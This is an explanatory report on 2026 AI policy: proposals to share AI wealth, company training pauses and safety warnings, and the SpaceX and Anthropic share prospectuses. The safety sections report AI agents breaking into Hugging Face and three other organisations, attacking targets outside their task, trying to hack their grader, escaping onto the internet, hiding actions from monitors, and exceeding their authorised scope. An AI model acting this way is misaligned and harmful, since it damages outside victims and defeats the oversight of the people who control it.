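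The 3 per cent tax could pay for retraining, but it couldn't replace many lost salaries. For every $100 billion of revenue, it would raise $3 billion, or about $11 for each American adult. Axios thought the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects, but to raise $1 trillion in a single year, AI companies would need revenue of $33 trillion, which is more than the output of the US economy in 2025.

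According to Kahn, Amodei called in January 2026 for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at the unusually large profits he expects AI companies to make. He warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of the tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". He also wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company was matching.

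The founders' pledge is a more substantial commitment than a policy paper, because they would give away most of their fortunes. But the money would go to philanthropy, so displaced workers have no claim on it and the public doesn't decide how to spend it.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

Altman had proposed a much larger scheme in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title extends a rule of thumb about computer chips, whose power for a given price roughly doubles every two years, to the price of everything else. Altman expected AI to make labour very cheap and most wealth to come from companies and land. He therefore wanted to tax those two things through an American Equity Fund:

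1. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value.
2. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash.
3. Every adult would receive an equal portion of the shares and the cash.

Altman estimated that US companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double within a decade. A 2.5% tax on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of the 250 million adults he counted. He expected the tax itself to reduce these values, so he put the payment at about $13,500 a year. That is less than the 2025 US poverty guideline of $15,650 for a person living alone, although Altman expected AI to make each dollar buy much more.

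Existing shareholders would pay for most of this by owning less of their companies. If they gave up 2.5% of their shares every year, they would still own about 78% of their original stake after ten years and 60% after twenty. Altman suggested phasing the tax in, so that it would reach 2.5% only once the economy had grown by 50%.

Altman defended the idea in a seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). He said that if Amazon's shares rise by 25%, someone who was given $3,000 resents Jeff Bezos for getting richer, while someone who owns an Amazon share is pleased. He also told the audience that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

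William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, loved the idea of making everyone an owner but worried that if a government taxes only companies and land, people can avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that these assets matter less because a yacht doesn't grow into a bigger fortune, and that taxing companies is relatively easy because they have a share price. Gale also doubted that shares would work much better than cash in the short run, though he thought people would be more likely to save them.

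### From cash to compute

Altman later became less enthusiastic about cash payments. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that he now favours "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum. According to Quartz, he also wants society to have "an ownership share in whatever AI creates". Shared ownership isn't much of a change, since his 2021 plan already included shares.

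People given compute instead of money would have to sell it to pay for food and housing, unless they had a profitable use for it. Its price may also fall quickly. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a fixed amount of AI use worth $10,000 today would cost $1,000 a year from now, although a fixed share of the world's computing power might hold its value better.

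A compute payment would also suit companies that sell AI. OpenAI would gain a very large customer if the government bought the compute, but AI companies would bear the cost if they had to give it away. The same question of who pays applies to Suleyman's "universal basic provision", which would treat access to powerful AI almost as an entitlement.

### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI published its own list of remedies on 6 April 2026. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces them as "intentionally early and exploratory". The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* summarises the paper, whose main economic proposals are:

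- a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens
- higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on companies' sustained profits from AI, and on "automated labor"
- trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, which would become permanent if productivity held up
- cash and training support that would start automatically when job losses passed a set threshold.

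The paper leaves open who would finance the fund. Fortune (2026) describes it as "seeded in part by AI companies", while The Decoder notes that policymakers and the companies would have to work out the financing. OpenAI thus accepts that AI companies should contribute but does not name an amount.

Employers would pay for the shorter week. Someone who works 32 hours instead of 40 for the same salary costs 25% more per hour, so the employer breaks even only if that person produces 25% more per hour. AI might well make that possible in an office, but a nurse or a bus driver can't easily fit five days of work into four.

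An objection Gale made four years earlier to Bill Gates's idea of a robot tax also applies to the tax on automated labour. Gale said he didn't understand what a robot was. If it is anything that saves labour, then washing machines and Microsoft Windows are robots. A tax on AI profits avoids this problem because the government doesn't have to decide which software replaced which worker.

OpenAI's own commitments were small. It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models, and it opened a venue in Washington for discussions. Its foundation later committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope and to test ways of sharing the gains, according to Axios. That is a large sum for a charity but less than one dollar per American adult.

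Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that such huge reforms won't happen by themselves, and that the industry should put its lobbying money behind them, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*. OpenAI's president was then a leading donor to a campaign against state AI laws. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, recognised most of the ideas from meetings she had attended in 2023 and 2024.

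Others were more generous. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought OpenAI was right that governments are behind, though she didn't want the company to settle the debate it had started. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* found OpenAI's paper more comprehensive than anything public institutions had produced. The proposals would cost OpenAI real money if Congress enacted them, so they aren't purely self-serving. But OpenAI risks very little by supporting a tax while Congress shows no sign of passing it.

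| Proposal | Who would pay | What the proposer has committed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's token tax | AI companies, and probably their customers through higher prices | Nothing to the tax itself, but the founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to philanthropy |
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Owners of large companies and land | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's 2026 paper | AI companies, rich investors and employers, in unsettled proportions | Research grants, model credits and $250 million from its foundation |
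| Musk's universal high income | The federal government | Nothing specific |

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk promises the most. At a Saudi-US investment forum in November 2025, he described a future in which AI and robots do almost all the work, jobs are optional, and everyone receives a "universal high income" from the state. He has since called for the federal government to send the cheques. Quartz complained that Musk mentions the question of how to distribute the wealth without really solving it.

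The US has about 270 million adults, and its economy produced about $31 trillion in 2025, according to official statistics. The table shows the total cost of paying every adult each of several possible amounts. It compares these totals with output now and after ten years of growth, assuming that prices and the number of adults stay the same.

| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Share of 2025 output | Share after ten years of 2% growth | Share after ten years of 10% growth |
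|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13,500 | $3.6 trillion | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| $30,000 | $8.1 trillion | 26% | 21% | 10% |
| $60,000 | $16.2 trillion | 52% | 43% | 20% |
| $100,000 | $27 trillion | 87% | 71% | 34% |

A typical full-time American worker earns about $60,000 a year, so that is a modest interpretation of "high". Paying it to every adult today would take more than half of the country's output. The federal government collects about 17% of output in revenue and already spends more than that.

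Musk answers that output will grow enormously, and the last column gives him some support. Ten years of growth at 10%, the rate in Amodei's scenario, would make the $60,000 payment affordable in principle. It would still take 20% of output, so the government would have to more than double its share of the economy's income to pay for it and keep its existing programmes. The US economy has usually grown by 2% or 3% a year in recent decades, and at 2% the payment would still take 43% of output after ten years.

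He also argues that the cheques won't cause inflation, because robots will produce so many more goods. Prices tend to rise when spending grows faster than the supply of things to buy, so this could be true if output grows before the cheques are sent. If the government created new money for the cheques before then, prices would rise. If it raised the money through taxes, it would mostly be moving spending from one group to another, so inflation would be less of a worry. Some things, such as land in Manhattan, would stay scarce however many goods robots produced.

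In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that money won't matter by 2036. *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the reaction. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, said the prediction would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He has warned that without active policy a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. Both men profit if investors believe in the abundance, but Khosla's condition is serious, because robots could produce plenty for everyone and still belong to a few people.

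Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London, doubts that the owners will share much. She argues that people who have secured their wealth rarely choose to dilute it, and that the executives want to keep the chips and models and give everyone else an allowance. The second claim is a little unfair to Altman, whose 2021 plan would have transferred shares as well as cash. Amodei has also accepted the point about power, at least in words. In a passage from his January essay, quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, he wrote that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

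Hertz's objection about other countries is harder to answer. If AI replaces call-centre workers in Manila and the profits go to California, an American wealth fund pays the Filipino workers nothing. Altman told the 2022 seminar that the world would eventually need a global solution, but he didn't propose one. Hertz suggests an international fund, paid for by a levy on the largest AI and cloud companies, and admits it would be politically difficult.

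## The warnings and training pauses of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept warning about future AI systems, but they also had to explain accidents with their existing ones, and each suspended some of its training. For much of the year both were preparing to sell shares, so critics could find a commercial reason for almost any warning. A chronological account shows what each company was doing and selling when it made its statements, though it can't settle what the executives believed.

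### February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on if-then rules. For example, if a model could help to make biological weapons, it needed stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version that dropped this pledge. Amodei had published his long essay on the dangers of AI the month before.

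Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Stronger models are out before longer laboratory trials finish. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, citing the think tank RAND, which had written that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

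An executive was blunter, telling Time magazine that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a roadmap of safety targets, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

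Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because if only the most careful developer stops, the others still reach the dangerous level, and the careful one has less money and influence when they do. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when the company would rather not pause. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image rather supports the critics, since Odysseus told his sailors to tie him up because he knew he would want to change his mind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

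### June: two papers, two models and two share filings

In early June, Anthropic returned to the subject of recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself*, which said that AI that can build itself could bring "enormous good" in science and healthcare, but might also make humans more likely to lose control. Daily Sabah reported that the company considered full recursive self-improvement plausible but uncertain. A few days later, OpenAI predicted it would happen by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, because an automated researcher could speed up scientific discovery.

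OpenAI and Anthropic both compared AI to cars. OpenAI wrote that AI could be made safe the way seatbelts, speed limits and driving licences had made cars safer. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wanted "the option to be able to take your foot off the gas" and to brake.

OpenAI and Anthropic also suggested that the industry might slow down together, though neither offered to slow down by itself. OpenAI floated a multilateral body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead.

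Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that in that fortnight both companies also released their most powerful models so far, offered developers free tools, and filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's new model was Fable 5, the public counterpart of the Mythos models it had restricted in April.

Anthropic's condition makes sense if each company wants everyone to slow down but fears being the only one to do so. But an insincere company would make the same offer, because it would not have to slow down until someone found a way to verify that every competitor, including those in China, had stopped. Gary Marcus, the AI critic who had testified alongside Altman in 2023, told Daily Sabah that the talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash against AI. Meredith Whittaker,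 the president of the messaging app Signal, objected that the real dangers were already present, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power.

That same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also argued that governments should have the authority to intervene when companies deploy AI systems that pose significant risks.

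### July: the accidents and the staff letter

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI only found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

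Before the July incidents, companies had mostly asked the public to trust forecasts about loss of control. The incidents were much smaller than anything in those forecasts, but they had real victims. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim spoke publicly before OpenAI did, which makes it hard to see the incident as planned publicity.

Employees of the leading AI companies also published an open letter that month, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Jack Clark's newsletter. This was a much weaker request than asking their employers to slow down immediately, since the tools would only make it possible to slow down later. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founders of Anthropic, and employees of Google DeepMind and Meta.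 Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted more than 1,100 signatories, while the think tank IFP counted over 1,300.

### September: Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in the second week of September. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Lichtenberg compared this with the 6.1 million views for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and the roughly 1 million views in two days for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's argument was not obviously new, and Lichtenberg warned that the size of his audience isn't evidence that he was right.

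Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed his colleague Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

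Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. It would be a strange way to market to investors, who might like to hear that a company's product is powerful, but probably not that the company doesn't know how to control the next one.

Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, joined the company's board and its safety committee that week. He gave a similar warning, writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

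### What "over 10%" means

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. It means roughly that he is at least as confident that humanity will go extinct within ten years as he would be of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 10 red and 90 white balls.

It isn't a frequency. An engineer who says that one engine in ten fails has counted failed engines, but nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI. The figure has to come from arguments, and it is very sensitive to them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone multiplies three guesses:

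- a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade
- a 50% chance that, if so, nobody has learned to control it by then
- a 40% chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence then kills everyone.

The result is 10%. Raising the guesses to 60%, 60% and 50% gives 18%, and lowering them to 40%, 40% and 30% gives 4.8%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can get results that differ by a factor of almost four.

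Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. Hubinger's estimate must therefore include a guess about how people will behave. If his warning made them more careful, the correct estimate would fall.

Such an estimate is almost impossible to test. A weather forecaster who often says "10%" can check whether it rains on about one in ten of those days, but Hubinger's forecast concerns a single event, and nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Survival would also prove little. Suppose an observer finds two forecasters equally credible, one who says 10% and one who says 1%. After a decade without extinction, the observer should give the second forecaster's view a weight of 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%,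 up from 50%.

The figures that people quote side by side also cover different outcomes and time periods. Hubinger's is for a ten-year period. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is for AI causing human extinction, and Axios' account of it gives no time limit. Amodei's 25%, given in 2025, is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

The number is still meaningful. A 10% chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and even a 1% chance amounts to 80 million, so in practice the difference between 1% and 10% matters less than the difference between either of them and almost zero. Axios observed that people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while everyone else takes it as a safety warning. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that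 the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is too kind to the AI companies in one respect, because people can refuse to fly but can't opt out of the risk from AI. But people inside the laboratories often believe that someone less careful will build superintelligence if they don't, a problem airlines don't face.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to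 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this by itself. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.
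2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. Both of his reasons date from after February, so he could support dropping the old pledge and then ask for a slowdown without contradicting himself. But he wanted a coordinated slowdown, and the only step Anthropic took alone was letting in evaluators, which doesn't in itself slow development.

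Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists Demis Hassabis as a supporter too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, then added that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public but that research itself was unlikely to slow. This is a big qualification, because Amodei's first worry was about companies using their models internally to build better ones, and withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent that.

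Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", although he announced the voluntary White House accord two weeks later.

China's reaction was also hostile. The state-run Global Times saw an attempt to preserve American dominance through technological barriers. Amodei had made that charge easy to make by calling for restrictions alongside any slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists them, including limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If he is right that China must not overtake the democracies, those limits allow time for a slowdown, but they also give China a reason to refuse one.

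Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected on different grounds. He agreed that the commercial race was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing its share sale and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. As the leader, it would benefit from a slowdown that held every company in place. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei partly shared his doubts, since two of the three steps involve governments.

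### Five delays

The companies also did things that cost them time. The table lists the main ones.

| Announced or reported | Company | What stopped | Length | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training by trial and reward to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, and concern about Astra's hacking abilities |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking evaluations, and the riskier training environments | Several weeks | The breaches of three organisations |
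| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and letting them use tools | 11 days | A research model getting onto the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | Poor results in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident |

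As part of its August pause, OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra the following week, so the pause didn't keep the model from customers for long. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, including a pause on training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The riskier environments could give an AI agent more chances to do harm.

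OpenAI's September pause was broader but shorter. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which implies that it began on 20 September. Press Trust of India gave the same date for the escape, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September.

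During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It then barred internet access during frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier review had found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

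GPT-6.1 Astra differs somewhat because OpenAI withheld a product it had already built. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up or postponed revenue from the October release by shelving it, and no accident with that model had forced the decision.

It's hard to say how much the delays hurt the companies. OpenAI said in November that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). But a company whose software has broken into other people's systems has reasons to stop and repair it, including lawsuits and angry customers, even if its executives aren't worried about extinction. Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the five that a company attributed to a general wish for more safety.

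### November: a delay without an accident

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began trading on the stock market ten days later, after raising $81 billion. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

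Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before.

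Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited internal use of another, and moved technical staff into safety and security. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors didn't seem to mind, though they may have been reacting to something else.

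The delay came after the share sale, so it can't have helped to sell those shares. But it also shows that Anthropic could slow down alone, though it had argued in February that doing so made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would let regulators block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their abilities. This is close to the if-then rule of 2023, except that it would bind every frontier company. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic itself would experiment with a 14-day wait.

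OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the idea built on a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eighteen months before the proposal, Altman had asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down".

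OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. An auditor could run every company's model on the same text and compare the results. But a company can make a model much more capable after pretraining, by training it on tasks or giving it tools, without improving its perplexity. So OpenAI wanted other tests as well, and said the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. It also promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time.

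Neither proposal satisfied people who want to stop superintelligence altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban it, and that safety experts thought Amodei's plan would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised both companies for letting evaluators in, but complained that neither had given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

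Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi saw no explanation of how the company would find that out. The 2023 policy was meant to provide one by tying a pause to measured capabilities, but Anthropic abandoned it partly because the measurements were so unclear.

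## What the SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses told investors

SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026, and each had to tell investors in a prospectus what could go wrong. A serious error or omission in a prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars in shareholder claims, so the warnings serve a legal purpose as well as informing investors. Readers need some knowledge of the law to judge how much these warnings reveal about what the company believes.

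### The law on risk factors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what a prospectus must contain. Item 105 of its Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make its shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts weigh its probability and the size of the harm, so an unlikely event can be material if the harm would be large enough. The SEC discourages warnings that any company could give. If the risk factors fill more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

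Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if, on the day it took effect, the prospectus misstated a material fact or left out one that investors needed. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the filing, the directors, the banks that underwrote the sale, and experts such as auditors for the parts they certified. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

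Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic had left out a serious security failure and the shares were worth $50 when the buyers sued, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general slump in technology shares. People who bought on the stock market would also have to show that their shares came from the offering and not from another source, such as an employee who sold early, which is often impossible.

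Warnings protect a company against claims that it hid a danger, and can also protect it against claims over failed forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, listed companies generally aren't liable for a failed forecast if they identified it as a forecast and put meaningful warnings beside it. But Congress excluded initial public offerings from this "safe harbour", so neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could use it for its prospectus.

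Judges had already developed a similar rule, known as "bespeaks caution", that does cover a first share sale. In a well-known 1993 case, buyers of bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino complained that the prospectus was too optimistic about repaying them. An appeals court rejected the claim because the prospectus had also described the specific risks in detail. A company that tells investors its product may cure cancer thus has a legal reason to explain in the same document what could go wrong, which partly accounts for the mixture of abundance and catastrophe in these prospectuses.

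The protection has limits. In 2021 an appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned that privacy failures might happen but hadn't mentioned one it had already found. After its models had broken into three organisations, Anthropic couldn't describe such attacks as merely possible without legal risk.

SEC staff read drafts before a sale and may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. The covers of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both carry the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company some weeks after the sale, and these could show whether its staff asked for any of Anthropic's wording about catastrophe.

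### SpaceX's mission and its doubts

SpaceX filed its prospectus publicly on 20 May 2026, three months after it absorbed xAI. The company described its mission in terms of a civilisation that uses its star's full energy. The idea comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed ranking civilisations by their energy use. No investor can expect to see this mission completed, because the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

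SpaceX also presented itself as protection against existential risk. This is Musk's usual argument for settling other planets, since people living there could survive a disaster that destroyed life on Earth. SpaceX treats the risk of extinction as a reason to invest, whereas Anthropic treats it as a danger that could come from AI, the technology it sells. SpaceX also sells AI, which Musk more than a decade ago called perhaps the biggest existential threat to mankind.

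SpaceX claimed a "total addressable market" of $28.5 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. The term means all the money customers might spend, with any company, on the kinds of products SpaceX sells or hopes to sell. The figure isn't a forecast of SpaceX's revenue, and investors can't easily prove it wrong because it depends mostly on which industries the company chooses to count.

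SpaceX was much more cautious in its risk factors than Musk was in public. Musk wants to put AI data centres in orbit, where the sun shines almost all the time, and said at Davos in January that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. In its prospectus, SpaceX warned that orbital AI computing "may not achieve commercial viability". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can expect a project to succeed and accept that it might not.

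Investors also can't infer much about the odds from the word "may", because a careful lawyer would want the same sentence whether the chance of failure was 5% or 95%. Risk factors are therefore a poor guide to how worried a company is, and Anthropic's warnings about extinction have the same problem.

Investors still bought SpaceX's shares, which sold at $135 each and raised $75 billion, then the largest amount ever raised in an initial public offering. The total reached $85.7 billion after the underwriters used their option to buy more shares. The shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, 12 June, and traded at about $147 in late September, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

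### The letter from Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, begins with a letter signed by all seven co-founders. They argued that highly capable AI would "become widely available within a few years" and promised to help "bring forth an age of miracles", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*. They also asked future shareholders not to see buying the shares as a simple investment, newmoney reports.

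Anthropic's founders named four kinds of danger: misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption. On authoritarian abuse, they warned that governments may use AI to build surveillance states and make themselves "much more difficult to dislodge". They responded in one sentence, committing Anthropic to working with free societies as a counterweight. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) points out that a page earlier the founders had described selling AI to the US government and its allies for purposes including "intelligence collection". Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, objected that democracies can build surveillance states too.

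Anthropic told investors that maintaining its ban on customers using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons had cost it revenue. After a public dispute over these limits in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said the dispute could do further damage however the court case ends.

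The letter's fourth danger, economic disruption, is closely connected to the market Anthropic described, which consists of work people now do. Anthropic didn't state a total addressable market but implied one of $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's analysis. The figure is the company's estimate of the value of the work that knowledge workers around the world did in 2025. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that the disruption would be like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also mentioned a commitment of $200 million, equal to 0.0005% of the implied market, to work with governments on studying such changes.

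Anthropic hedged its statements about the benefits of AI as well as those about the dangers. Its prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times by the Los Angeles Times's count. In the risk factors, the company wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

### Anthropic's warnings about its own models

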